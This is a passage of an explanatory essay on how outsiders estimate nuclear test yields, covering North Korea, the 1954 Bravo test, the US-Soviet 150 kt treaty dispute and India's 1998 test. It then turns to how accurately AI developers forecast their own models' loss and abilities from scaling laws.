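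The two isotopes can also show when the explosion happened. Xenon-135 has a half-life of about 0.4 days and xenon-133 has one of about five days, so after two days only 3 percent of the xenon-135 remains, compared with 76 percent of the xenon-133. Physicists know the proportions in which fission produces them, so they can calculate the time of the explosion from the ratio in a sample. If that time matches the seismic signal, the explosion was nuclear.

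The US government did not say which radioactive materials its aircraft or ground stations had found. On 25 October South Korea announced that it had detected radioactive xenon from the test. The US and South Korean findings, together with the seismic signal, ruled out a hoax. Xenon-133 alone would have been weaker evidence, because it also comes from reactors and, as FAS's *US Says North Korean Test Was Nuclear* notes, possibly from plants that reprocess nuclear fuel.

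Xenon could not show how large the explosion was, because nobody outside North Korea knew what fraction of the gas had escaped. A small explosion that leaked a lot would look the same as a larger one that leaked a little. The gas also could not show why the yield was low. Harold Smith, a former Pentagon official, made this point in a note published with Garwin and von Hippel's article, and added that debris from a test above ground would have revealed much more about the design.

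Smith thought the gases could distinguish plutonium from uranium, and American newspapers reported that they had shown the device used plutonium. Hecker doubted the reports because such information is hard to obtain and no government had confirmed it. But the director of North Korea's Yongbyon nuclear center told him that the device had used plutonium metal, and his statement is better evidence than the anonymous leaks.

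A later episode shows the limits of radioactive gas as evidence. In May 2010, stations in South Korea, Japan and Russia detected isotopes that suggested another small test. In *Seismological Constraints on Proposed Low-Yield Nuclear Testing in Particular Regions*, Schaff, Kim and Richards (2012) searched seismic recordings for the proposed dates and concluded that only an explosion below about magnitude 2, or roughly half a ton of TNT in stable rock, could have gone undetected. Chinese seismologists later found a tiny event on 12 May 2010, but further analysis suggested that it was an earthquake.

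### Three explanations for the low yield

North Korean officials told Hecker that the test was "powerful and fully successful" and that reports of failure did not "conform to reality". Outsiders proposed three other explanations.

Many commentators assumed that North Korea had tried to copy the Nagasaki bomb, which yielded about 20 kt, and that the copy had fizzled. Kang and Hayes report in *Did North Korea Successfully Conduct a Nuclear Test?* that the first tests of seven other countries yielded between about 9 and 60 kt. Garwin and von Hippel agree that something must have gone wrong if the design was of the Nagasaki type. A stray neutron is one possible cause, and in 1945 Oppenheimer estimated a 2 percent chance that one would reduce the Nagasaki bomb's yield to less than 1 kt. Won-Young Kim's seismic estimate also fits a fizzle, and *Latest Korea nuke test dwarfed previous ones* (2013),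 an account of that work, describes the first test as a "relative fizzle". But a seismic estimate of a low yield can't show what yield the designers intended.

Chinese nuclear specialists thought the device was simple and deliberately small. They told Hecker that North Korea had chosen 4 kt to be certain the tunnel would contain the explosion. They thought getting 1 kt after aiming for 4 was respectable for a first attempt, and called the test "successful, but not perfect". Hecker found this explanation the most likely, but he admitted that a 20 kt explosion is easier to seal in completely than one of 1 to 4 kt. He suggested the North Koreans may have worried more about the tunnel bursting open than about a slow leak.

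Garwin and von Hippel favored the explanation that the designers had tried to go directly to a weapon of 500 to 1,000 kg. The Nagasaki bomb weighed about 4 tons, far too much for any North Korean missile. A lighter design would explain both the modest forecast and the failure to reach it. Hecker agreed that a compact device could easily fall short, since it is hard to get everything right the first time, but he thought attempting one would have been a big step for a first test.

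The last two explanations depend on the 4 kt forecast, and both still involve a partial failure. A small design explains why the yield was below 20 kt, but not why it was below 4 kt. The forecast may also be unreliable, since North Korea could have given China a low figure to make a weak explosion less embarrassing.

The depth of the test gives the forecast some independent support. Murphy and colleagues cite a rule by which 200 meters is almost exactly the normal depth for a 4 kt explosion, while a 20 kt explosion would need about 350 meters. This evidence is weak because the depth estimate is uncertain by about 100 meters and North Korea may not have followed the rule. But even at 300 meters, the tunnel would have suited a yield of about 12 kt, so the testers probably weren't expecting 20 kt.

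### The tests from 2009 to 2017

North Korea tested again on 25 May 2009, 12 February 2013, 6 January and 9 September 2016, and 3 September 2017. The table covers the first two tests and the last two. The magnitudes come from the International Data Centre, as given by Murphy and colleagues and by *Seismic events found by waveform cross correlation* (2021). The third column shows the results of applying the stable-rock formula to those magnitudes. The figures of about 20 and 250 kt come from Thorne Lay, a seismologist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, and colleagues. AGU's *2017 North Korean nuclear test order of magnitude larger than previous tests* (2019) describes their work.

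| Test | m_b | Yield from the formula | Other estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2006 | 4.1 | 0.34 kt | 0.4 kt (Sykes), 0.9 kt (Murphy and colleagues) |
| May 2009 | 4.5 | 1.2 kt | 2.2 kt (Kim), 4.6 kt (Murphy and colleagues) |
| September 2016 | 5.09 | 7 kt | About 20 kt (Lay and colleagues) |
| September 2017 | 6.07 | 145 kt | 140 kt (US intelligence), about 250 kt (Lay and colleagues) |

The detailed models by Murphy's and Lay's groups give higher yields than the formula for every test. If they are right, the constant *a* for these explosions was between about 4.0 and 4.3 rather than 4.45, presumably in part because North Korea buried the bombs so deep. This makes a yield near 1 kt in 2006 more plausible than one near 0.3 kt. Kim's estimates are lower because they seem to use the stable-rock constants. Kim gave the 2013 test a magnitude of 5.1 and a yield of 7.3 kt, which is almost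 exactly what the formula gives for that magnitude.

The second test, in 2009, makes it less likely that the 2006 device was a Nagasaki-type bomb spoiled by a stray neutron. Such bad luck would probably not have happened twice, so a second attempt at the same design should have yielded about 20 kt, but the 2009 test yielded between 2 and 5 kt. The simplest interpretation is that the designers aimed for about 4 kt in 2006, found the problem, and roughly reached their target in 2009. But the second test's depth of 550 meters would normally suit a far larger explosion, so they may have expected a higher yield from that device too, or they may have dug deeper to keep gas from escaping. The US *Statement by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence* (2009) said only that North Korea had "probably" conducted a nuclear explosion in the second test, with a yield of "approximately a few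 kilotons".

Seismic waves carry no information about a bomb's weight, so the later tests do not reveal whether the first device was simple or compact. But they do show that it was a mistake to judge the program's prospects from its first result. *Giving North Korea the Bomb*, published by 38 North in November 2010, argued that two tests did not yet prove that North Korea had a working weapon. That was a fair reading of the evidence, but seven years later the country exploded a device about nine times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, by the American estimate of 140 kt. Steven Gibbons, a geophysicist at the Norwegian seismic institute NORSAR, recalled that many people had dismissed the "little rumble" in 2006, and he now saw a very well-executed program. Lay still thought the earliest devices looked as if they hadn't worked very well, which could also be true.

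Estimates of the 2017 test's yield still vary widely. Scientists had published figures from 30 to 300 kt before Lay and colleagues narrowed the range to between 148 and 328 kt. American intelligence agencies put the yield at 140 kt, and they usually allow for a factor-of-two error, which would mean 70 to 280 kt. Part of the disagreement comes from differing magnitudes. The US Geological Survey gave 6.3, which the stable-rock formula converts to about 290 kt, twice the yield for the International Data Centre's 6.07.

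Lay's group improved on this by analyzing all six tests together. A P wave that travels up from an explosion reflects off the surface and distorts the signal recorded far away. The distortion depends on the explosion's depth and yield, so the group looked for the depths and yields that would make the six signals match once it had removed the reflections. The method gives accurate ratios between the yields but much less certain absolute values. Gibbons, who was not involved, said that if North Korea revealed the exact yield of one test, seismologists could accurately calculate the others. He doubted that anyone could do much better without such information.

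Even an exact yield would leave the type of bomb uncertain. North Korea called the 2017 device a hydrogen bomb and published a photograph of Kim Jong-un beside a casing of the right shape for one. According to Lay, either a modest fusion device or a boosted fission bomb could have produced 250 kt.

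## When outside estimates and official yields disagree

North Korea never published a yield for its 2006 test, so there was no official figure to compare with foreign estimates. Outsiders have disputed other governments' claims about bombs. In 1954 Japanese chemists found evidence in Bravo's ash of something the United States had kept secret about the bomb. In the 1980s the United States accused the Soviet Union of breaking a treaty limit on yields, largely because of a mistake in converting seismic magnitudes to kilotons. The yield of India's 1998 hydrogen bomb is still in dispute, even among people who ran the test.

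### The ash from the *Lucky Dragon*

When the *Lucky Dragon* reached port two weeks after Bravo, doctors needed to know which radioactive elements its crew had swallowed and breathed in. Yasushi Nishiwaki, a biophysicist from Osaka, asked the US Atomic Energy Commission for a list, but according to Distillations' *Atomic Tuna* (2026), he never heard back. Japanese chemists had to analyze the ash themselves. *Radiochemical Analysis of "Bikini Ashes" fallen on Board the No.5 Fukuryu Maru* (Kimura, Minami and colleagues, 1954) describes how a group at the University of Tokyo began work on 18 March at the request of the university's hospital.

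The ash was mostly calcium hydroxide, which forms when heat turns coral to lime and the lime takes up water. The chemists added ordinary elements that carried the radioactive traces of similar ones out of solution with them. They also passed the material through a resin that holds some elements more tightly than others. They had detected 17 radioactive isotopes by the end of March and about 30 by May, according to Mizukawa (2015), in *Late Japanese physicist stirred international opinion against nuclear weapons*. Most were ordinary fission fragments, but one was uranium-237, which forms when a fast neutron hits the common isotope of uranium:

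neutron + uranium-238 → uranium-237 + 2 neutrons

A neutron needs about 6 MeV to turn ordinary uranium into uranium-237, more than most fission neutrons have but well below the 14 MeV of fusion neutrons. A lot of uranium-237 therefore meant that fusion neutrons had struck a lot of ordinary uranium. The group's leader, Kenjiro Kimura, was unusually well placed to recognize the isotope because he had helped discover it shortly before the war (Ikeda 2011, *The discoveries of uranium 237 and symmetric fission*).

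Uranium-237 has a half-life of less than seven days, so less than a thousandth of it remains after ten weeks. The chemists found it before it decayed away, and it made up about 20 percent of the ash's radioactivity, give or take 10. Yamamoto, who checked the old work around 1995, gives this figure in *ビキニ原爆被災事件から半世紀* ("Half a century since the Bikini bomb accident"). Uranium-237 decays into neptunium-237, which lasts for millions of years, and Yamamoto found some in a scrap of palm fiber from the boat's fishing gear. From the neptunium he calculated that the uranium-237 had originally been about 17,000 times as radioactive as the plutonium in the sample. This is just within the range estimated by Kimura's group, 50,000 plus or minus 35,000.

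### Rotblat's inference

At a conference in Belgium at the end of August 1954, Nishiwaki gave a memorandum on the ash to Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had left the Manhattan Project during the war. Yamazaki (2013), in *Reporting to Europe the suffering from radiation exposure*, explains that Rotblat used it to estimate how much radioactive material the explosion had made, and was surprised by the amount. People outside the weapons programs generally thought that a hydrogen bomb used fission only to set off the fusion. Fusion leaves no fission fragments, so the fallout should have been modest for so large an explosion.

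Rotblat concluded that ordinary uranium surrounded the fusion stage and that fast neutrons from the fusion had split it. Ordinary uranium cannot sustain a chain reaction, but it will split if something else supplies enough fast neutrons. Bravo was therefore a "fission-fusion-fission bomb", and most of its energy came from the final fission.

Mizukawa's account stresses the uranium-237, while Yamazaki's stresses the quantity of fallout. Rotblat probably needed both. The uranium-237 showed that fusion neutrons had hit ordinary uranium, but not how much energy this had released. The quantity of fission fragments was a guide to the energy, although it could not show where in the bomb the fission had happened. It was also much harder to estimate, because nobody knew what fraction of the cloud had landed on one boat.

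A Soviet scientist soon checked the conclusion with different data. On 15 February 1955 the Atomic Energy Commission published radiation doses along Bravo's fallout path. In *Regarding the Nature of the Fallout Path of the Hydrogen Bomb*, a report from the archive of a Soviet weapons laboratory, Emanuel (1955) compared them with measurements from a 3 kt Soviet ground explosion, after adjusting for wind, cloud height and path width. If only a 0.5 Mt primary had fissioned, the dose 300 km away should have been 23 times lower than the Americans reported. The calculated doses matched the published ones almost completely on the assumption that all of the 14 Mt then attributed to Bravo came from fission.

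Emanuel concluded only that the bomb contained a large quantity of fissile material. But if dose is proportional to fission yield, the factor of 23 implies about 11.5 Mt of fission, close to the figure usually given today of about 10 of Bravo's 15 Mt. The match is partly luck, since Emanuel assumed a cloud 20 km high and the real one rose to 35 km. He had also read Rotblat's article, so he knew what answer to expect.

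The American authorities seem to have wanted to keep the fission of ordinary uranium secret. Scientists found two new elements, einsteinium and fermium, in the debris of Ivy Mike, and the government classified the discovery for more than two years. TIME guessed in *Bomb Born Elements* that the reason was to hide uranium-238's role in that test. By June 1955, though, Willard Libby of the Atomic Energy Commission was speaking publicly of a 10 Mt bomb with a uranium-238 casing, according to a news-agency report that Emanuel cites.

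Governments studied each other's debris too. Hans Bethe, who chaired the American committee that analyzed debris from the Soviet test of August 1953, said it showed that the device was not a true hydrogen bomb. In *The H-Bomb*, Hirsch and Mathews (1990) argue that Soviet scientists may have learned from Mike's debris that the fusion fuel had been strongly compressed, which Bethe called the "key to the whole business". They have no direct evidence for this. Bethe also told them that British scientists got the idea from debris the Americans had given them from a 1955 Soviet test. His recollection is second-hand and conflicts with John Ward's claim to have worked out the principle by himself at Aldermaston that year.

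### The 150-kiloton limit

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1974, banned underground tests of more than 150 kt. Neither country ratified it at first, but both said they would observe it. The Reagan administration later called several Soviet tests a "likely violation". The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) treated Soviet violations as fact and as an argument against further test bans.

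The accusation depended on how American analysts converted magnitudes into yields. They had learned much of this from explosions in Nevada whose yields they knew. Equal explosions produce weaker P waves in Nevada than at the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan, because the upper mantle beneath Nevada is hotter. Hot rock is less perfectly elastic, so it turns more of a wave's energy into heat with each vibration.

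Khalturin and colleagues give constants for the two sites that imply a magnitude of about 6.1 for a 150 kt explosion in Kazakhstan and 5.7 for one in Nevada. An analyst who applied the Nevada formula to the Soviet explosion would estimate its yield at about 470 kt, three times the limit. American analysts knew they had to correct for this difference, but they argued over how much. Subtracting only 0.2 from the Soviet magnitude, instead of the full 0.4, would still make a legal 150 kt test look like one of about 260 kt.

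Adding more stations could not solve the problem. If each station's reading has a random error of 0.3, averaging 16 stations reduces the error to less than 0.1, which changes the estimated yield by about a quarter. The difference between the sites stays at 0.4 however many stations there are, because the waves reaching every station first pass through the same cool rock. An insufficient correction for this difference made all the Soviet tests look too large, whereas random errors would have made some look too large and others too small.

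Seismologists got a better check by calculating yields from surface waves, which the hot rock affects much less. They found that the seven largest Soviet tests between 1976 and 1982 had nearly identical yields, close to 150 kt. One would expect this from a country testing up to the limit, and it would be a strange coincidence if the Soviet Union had been ignoring the limit.

Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, blamed the accusations on a failure to allow properly for differences between the sites. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties*, a 1988 report for Congress, found the pattern of Soviet yields consistent with compliance. A test slightly over the 150 kt limit could still have escaped notice, because an estimate with a random error cannot distinguish 150 kt from 160.

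### The joint experiment of 1988

The best way to determine the size of the correction was to measure a Soviet explosion from close by. In August and September 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other's scientists measure an explosion this way at its test site.

The American method used a cable in a separate hole near the bomb, roughly 50 feet away according to *Test ban compliance*, an article in *Science*. As the shock wave spreads through the rock, it crushes and short-circuits the cable at a point that moves along it. Instruments at the surface track that point, which moves faster when the explosion is stronger. Hot rock hundreds of kilometers away barely affects the method, so its errors have different causes from those of seismic measurements made from far away.

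The two governments had agreed on explosions of between 100 and 150 kt. The one in Kazakhstan had a magnitude of about 6.0, which the formula for stable rock converts to 117 kt and the Nevada formula to about 370 kt. Only the first figure falls within the agreed range, so the full correction of about 0.4 was roughly right.

One explosion can't show whether the correction is the same for every yield or every part of the test site. In 1989, Soviet scientists published yields for some older explosions in Kazakhstan, and Ringdal (1989) compared them with recordings from Norway. In June 1990, Presidents Bush and Gorbachev signed new verification rules that included seismic monitoring of all tests with a planned yield above 50 kt. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *TTBT Fact Sheet* (2017), the success of the joint experiment led to the treaty's ratification that December.

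Van der Vink and Paine argue that American opponents of a test ban misrepresented the uncertainty in seismic estimates as a fatal flaw. Paine was not neutral, since he had advised Senator Edward Kennedy on nuclear testing. But the joint experiment supports their view that the seismologists' methods worked, as long as the correction was right.

### India's hydrogen bomb

On 11 May 1998 India exploded three devices simultaneously at Pokhran, in the Rajasthan desert. They were a hydrogen bomb, a fission bomb and a device that yielded less than a kiloton. The Bhabha Atomic Research Centre (BARC), the laboratory behind the devices, put the hydrogen bomb at about 45 kt and the fission bomb at 15 kt. American weapons scientists put the total for all three at only 15 to 25 kt, according to Physics Today (1998).

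The US Geological Survey gave the combined explosion a magnitude of 5.2. A total of 60 kt should have registered about 5.8 in stable rock and 5.4 even in Nevada. The formulas convert 5.2 to 10 kt in stable rock and 38 kt in Nevada, which suggests a lower yield than India announced. But nobody outside India had an independently measured yield from Pokhran, and Nuclear Weapon Archive notes that the available formulas differ by more than a factor of 4.

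Among other arguments for the higher figure, BARC's scientists said that P waves from the two larger explosions had partly cancelled each other, which reduced the average magnitude. Douglas (2001), in *The yields of the Indian nuclear tests of 1998*, considers this assumption unjustified, and the geometry suggests why. The shafts were only about a kilometer apart, and waves that reach distant stations leave the site steeply downward, so one set would lag the other by less than a tenth of a second. Very little would cancel, because each vibration lasts about a second.

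In its newsletter, BARC (1998) also used surface waves, calculating a total of 58 kt from an average surface-wave magnitude of 3.62 and calling it a perfect match with the announced yield. But the individual readings vary too much to support such precision. Those from the US Geological Survey ranged from 3.4 to 3.8, which BARC's formula converts to yields from 32 to 95 kt. Surface-wave estimates can also be badly wrong, as they were for North Korea's 2009 test.

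A third argument was based on comparing the 1998 explosion with India's first test, in 1974. *Seismic analysis of Indian nuclear test*, an Indian study, found the 1998 yield to be 4.83 times as large. Comparing nearby explosions is a good method, as it was for North Korea's tests, but the result here depends on the 1974 yield, which outsiders also dispute. If the 1974 test yielded 12 kt, as India says, the 1998 total was 58 kt. According to Nuclear Weapon Archive, the lowest 1974 estimate from the formulas considered by the American seismologist Terry Wallace is 3.2 kt, which would make the 1998 total only 15 kt.

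Some critics claimed more than the evidence supported. Physics World's *India and Pakistan lied about nuclear tests* (1998) reported that India had exploded three devices that May instead of the five it claimed, because seismologists had detected nothing from the two tests India claimed for 13 May. India had said both were well under a kiloton, and a small explosion in loose, dry ground might have gone undetected.

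### Santhanam and the official reply

In August 2009 K. Santhanam, who had directed preparations at the test site, said publicly that the hydrogen bomb had yielded much less than India claimed. He had worked for the Defence Research and Development Organisation (DRDO), which had its own instruments at Pokhran. In *Pokhran-II thermonuclear test, a failure*, published in The Hindu, he described a meeting in late 1998 at which DRDO and BARC could not agree on the yield. The national security adviser took a "voice vote" among those present, including the military chiefs, and then said the government would stand by R. Chidambaram, who had led the atomic energy program.

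Santhanam argued that India should not rush to sign a treaty banning all tests, and a failed hydrogen bomb was a good reason to keep the option of testing. Varadarajan (2009), in *‘Fizzle’ claim for thermonuclear test refuted*, points out that only two years earlier Santhanam had seen no problem with making India's promise not to test legally binding, unless its security situation changed. But BARC had at least as strong a motive to defend its own bomb. P. K. Iyengar, a former head of the atomic energy program, also doubted the result and thought the fusion fuel had burned only partly.

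The government replied in September that the tests had achieved their scientific aims and that India could build weapons of up to about 200 kt. *Pokhran II not fully successful* reproduces the press release. Chidambaram repeated BARC's figures at a press conference. A. P. J. Abdul Kalam, Santhanam's superior at DRDO in 1998, also backed them. *Pokhran II not fully successful* quotes him as saying that measurements of radioactive material drilled from the site after the test had confirmed the hydrogen bomb's design yield.

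Part of the argument was about the fission bomb's yield, which Santhanam said DRDO's instruments had measured at 25 kt and Chidambaram insisted was 15 kt. Because the devices exploded together, distant seismometers recorded only their combined signal, so any estimate of the hydrogen bomb's yield depends on how much one subtracts for the fission bomb. The table shows the results of this subtraction, ignoring the smallest device.

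| Total yield | Hydrogen bomb if the fission bomb yielded 15 kt | Hydrogen bomb if it yielded 25 kt |
|---|---|---|
| 58 kt (BARC) | 43 kt | 33 kt |
| 25 kt (highest American estimate) | 10 kt | 0 |
| 15 kt (lowest American estimate) | 0 | Impossible |

The critics' figures are therefore hard to reconcile with each other. If DRDO was right about the fission bomb, the American totals leave no yield for the hydrogen bomb, although its primary alone should have produced some. Bharat Rakshak Monitor (2001), an Indian defense enthusiasts' site, cites an intermediate estimate of about 30 kt for the hydrogen bomb, which would be consistent with DRDO's fission figure if the total was near 55 kt.

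The hydrogen bomb probably yielded less than 45 kt, since the P waves were weak and India's explanation for them is poor. How much less is unresolved, and so is whether the fusion stage failed or only burned less fuel than planned. The drilled samples could probably settle both questions, but India has not released enough data for outsiders to check. India has not tested again, so outsiders cannot calibrate their estimates against a later explosion.

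### What outsiders can know

Outside estimates are most likely to match the designers' own when they depend on a ratio that stays the same as debris travels. The Tokyo chemists did not need access to Bikini because a small sample of debris, as with Trinity, was enough to compare uranium-237 with plutonium. Yield estimates from seismic waves can also be accurate once someone has measured one explosion at the same site from close by.

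Without such a measurement, agreement among outsiders may mean little. Seismologists who use the same formula will all be wrong if it doesn't suit the site. It is better to have a few estimates from different sources, such as P waves, surface waves, debris and readings from a cable beside the bomb, because these methods go wrong for different reasons.

A device's maker can also have trouble estimating its yield. BARC's published case relied heavily on seismic formulas and on its own figure for the 1974 test, so an error in either would have carried over to the 1998 estimates. Even with instruments at the site, BARC and DRDO differed by a factor of 1.7 on the yield of the fission bomb, the simpler of the two large devices.

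## How well AI developers predict their own models

Companies have to pay for large AI models before they know what the models will do. Training a leading model occupies thousands of chips for months, so developers first train much smaller models and extrapolate from the results. They can forecast very accurately how well a model will predict text on average, and fairly accurately how it will score on some tests. They are much worse at forecasting when a particular ability will appear or how a model will behave.

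Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of documents and code. They then train it further, largely through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to good results.

### Pretraining loss

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A researcher gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The loss for that word is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, so it is 1.39 at 25 percent and 0.69 at 50 percent. The model's loss, also known as log-perplexity, is the average over every word or word fragment in a test text.

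The loss falls smoothly as developers use more computing power, or compute. Researchers describe the curve with a formula called a scaling law:

*L*(*C*) = *E* + *A* × *C*^(−*α*)

Here *C* is the compute used in training. *E* is a floor that more compute can't lower, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Researchers find *E*, *A* and *α* by fitting the formula to small training runs. The table gives invented results for three such runs, with compute in multiples of the smallest run's.

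| Compute | Loss | Improvement on the previous run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | |
| 10 | 1.80 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 1.64 | 0.16 |

The later improvement is 0.8 times the earlier one. According to the formula, each tenfold increase in compute therefore leaves 80 percent of the loss above the floor, which makes *α* about 0.097. The step from 1 to 10 removed the other 20 percent, and that came to 0.20, so the loss above the floor started at 1.00. *A* and *E* are then both 1.00. A model with 10,000 times the compute of the largest small run is six tenfold steps above the smallest, so its forecast loss is:

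*L* = 1.00 + 1.00 × 0.8⁶ = 1.26

Such a calculation magnifies small errors. If the third run had given a loss of 1.65 instead of 1.64, the same steps would have put the floor at 1.20 and changed the forecast by 0.08, to 1.34.

Developers reduce this problem by fitting many runs, but they also have to train each small model well. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found that small models are very sensitive to settings that researchers choose before training, such as how quickly the model adjusts to new data. When they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings for each model size, they saw no scaling law. With 64 they got a rough one, and they needed 256 for an accurate one.

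A scaling law can also mislead developers about how to spend their compute. Lourie and colleagues give a fuller version of the formula, in which the loss depends on the number of adjustable values in the model, *N*, and the amount of training data, *D*:

*L* = *E* + *a* / *N*^*m* + *b* / *D*^*n*

Compute is proportional to *N* × *D*, so a developer with a fixed budget can make the model larger only by training it on less data. If the developer always chooses the best split, the formula reduces to the simpler one above, with *α* = *mn* / (*m* + *n*). If *m* and *n* are both 0.2, for example, *α* is 0.1, and a developer with ten times the compute should make both the model and the data about 3.2 times as large.

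The two best-known studies disagreed about how to split computing power between model size and training data. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues concluded that models should grow much faster than their data, but in 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that the two should grow at the same rate. Later researchers traced the disagreement to differences in method that mostly affect small models. By 2022 several developers had trained models, including OpenAI's GPT-3, on too little data for their size. Averaging more small runs would not have revealed the mistake if every run used the same method.

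### OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains probably the best-documented forecasts a developer has made about its own model. Shortly after training began, and without using any partial results, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on some of its own code that it had kept out of the training data. It fitted a scaling law to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and the forecast was very accurate.

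OpenAI also predicted how well GPT-4 would do on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. Its researchers did not extrapolate the share of attempts that passed. They took the logarithm of the pass rate for each problem, averaged the logarithms, and found that the result followed a power law:

−average of log(pass rate) = *α* × *C*^(−*k*)

If the quantity on the left halves with each tenfold increase in compute, from 2 to 1 to 0.5 to 0.25, the typical pass rate rises from 14 percent to 37, 61 and then 78 percent. Researchers can extrapolate the regular halving even though the pass rate rises unevenly.

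The small models in this forecast used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI registered its predictions before training finished, using only information available before it began. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The prediction for the third-easiest group was very accurate, and most of the others were almost as good. The main exception was the easiest group, on which GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

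This was a success, but the method works only for problems that small models can solve now and then. If small models never solve a problem, researchers have no pass rate to extrapolate. The forecasts therefore left out abilities that small models lack entirely, which would be the most important ones to know about in advance. OpenAI also published the forecasts after it knew the results, so readers can't tell whether it made others that failed.

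In the Hindsight Neglect task, a model has to judge whether a bet was sensible given the odds, regardless of whether the bettor won. Larger models had done worse than smaller ones, so anyone extrapolating would have expected GPT-4 to do badly, but it did well. OpenAI acknowledged that some capabilities remained hard to predict. It said it planned to register forecasts for various capabilities before future large training runs, and hoped other developers would do the same.

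### The dispute over emergent abilities

By then researchers were already arguing about whether anyone could forecast new abilities. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks, such as multi-digit arithmetic, on which small models scored near zero or no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. They called an ability emergent if larger models had it and smaller ones did not, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models.

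Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most of the jumps came from how researchers scored the tests. Many tests gave credit only if the whole answer was right. If an answer has ten parts and the model gets each part right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*¹⁰.

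| Chance of getting each part right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

If a test gives credit only when every part of a task is correct, a model that improves steadily on each part will appear to learn the task all at once. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit, many of the sudden jumps in scores became smooth curves.

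That helps explain the jumps, but they are still hard to forecast. People who use a model usually need the whole answer to be right. If an answer has ten parts, a forecaster who expected 90 percent accuracy on each part, when the true figure was 95, would predict a score of 35 percent and see 60. The forecaster also has to know beforehand which quantity will improve smoothly.

Later studies suggest that both sides were partly right. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18. On the other 28, larger models did worse, improved and then declined, showed a sudden breakthrough, or followed no clear pattern. A different scoring method removes some of the sudden jumps, but not all.

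Seemingly minor choices also changed the results. One test of common sense gave an erratic curve in one study and a clean one in another, although the studies differed only in details such as the number of answer choices. Lourie, Hu and Cho think better techniques may raise the share of predictable tasks above the 39 percent they found.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that forecasts test scores from a model's loss on each piece of text instead of from the average loss. Across 66 tasks, it did 44 percent better than a standard type of formula. The improvement suggests that earlier forecasts were less accurate partly because averaging the loss discards useful information.

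Test scores are still harder to forecast from small models than loss is. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) used smaller models to predict the score of a larger one that already existed. The forecasts were useful only if the largest of the small models was trained with at least about a hundredth of the target's compute, and even then the typical error was around 10 percent. OpenAI had forecast GPT-4's loss from models trained with a ten-thousandth of its compute.

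### What the loss leaves out

Predicting a model's abilities would be much easier if developers could forecast its loss and infer the abilities from that. Lourie and colleagues cite evidence that models trained on the same data have the same abilities when their pretraining loss is the same, even if they differ in size and design. But developers change their data from one generation to the next, and Raschka expects some future gains to come from data decisions, such as how much code to include.

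The loss also leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, whose pretraining losses were roughly the same. Their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. The scores appear to be on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. According to Epoch AI, the research group that maintains the index, the best score rose by about 11 points between o3 in April 2025 and GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026. At that rate, the 22-point gap equals more than a year and a half of progress, and a forecast based only on the loss would have missed it.

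Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tried to measure how much progress in general does not show up in pretraining loss. Among downloadable reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, performance at a given pretraining loss still improved 52 percent as fast as the performance of the best downloadable models, with a likely range of 35 to 75 percent. Ivanov is unsure whether the figure applies to the leading companies' private models. If it does, roughly half of recent progress would not show up in the loss.

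Kaplan (2026) takes a similar view in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan, who led the 2020 study of scaling laws and is now chief science officer at Anthropic, calls the loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but notes that it does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows.

### Models that fell short of expectations

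Some models have disappointed their developers. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, a news summary from late 2024, reports that employees at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had told several publications that their next models were falling short of expectations. All three companies responded by working more on techniques other than pretraining. In April 2025, Meta announced Llama 4 Behemoth, a very large model that it was still training. The Wall Street Journal reported the next month that Meta had delayed Behemoth's release because engineers were struggling to improve it enough.

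OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and many people found it disappointing for such a large model. But its pretraining seems to have gone well. According to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post in the AI newsletter Don't Worry About the Vase, GPT-4.5 had a similar loss to GPT-5.5, which came out more than a year later. So OpenAI may have forecast the loss correctly, while users and perhaps some of its own staff overestimated how much useful ability a lower loss would produce. GPT-4.5 was also competing with the new reasoning models, which gained far more from reinforcement learning for the same money.

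No factor error can be calculated for any of these cases, because the companies did not publish the numbers they had hoped for. A report that a model "fell short" may mean that it missed a careful forecast, or only that an executive was too optimistic. Employees who talk to reporters may also be more likely to mention disappointments than forecasts that came true.

### The sudden fall in OpenAI's loss

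On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5. According to *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), the company was willing to show competitors where it stood because Pachocki, its chief scientist, wants developers to use the loss as a shared measure when they set safety standards. He wants this because he believes that most other AI techniques harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict text.

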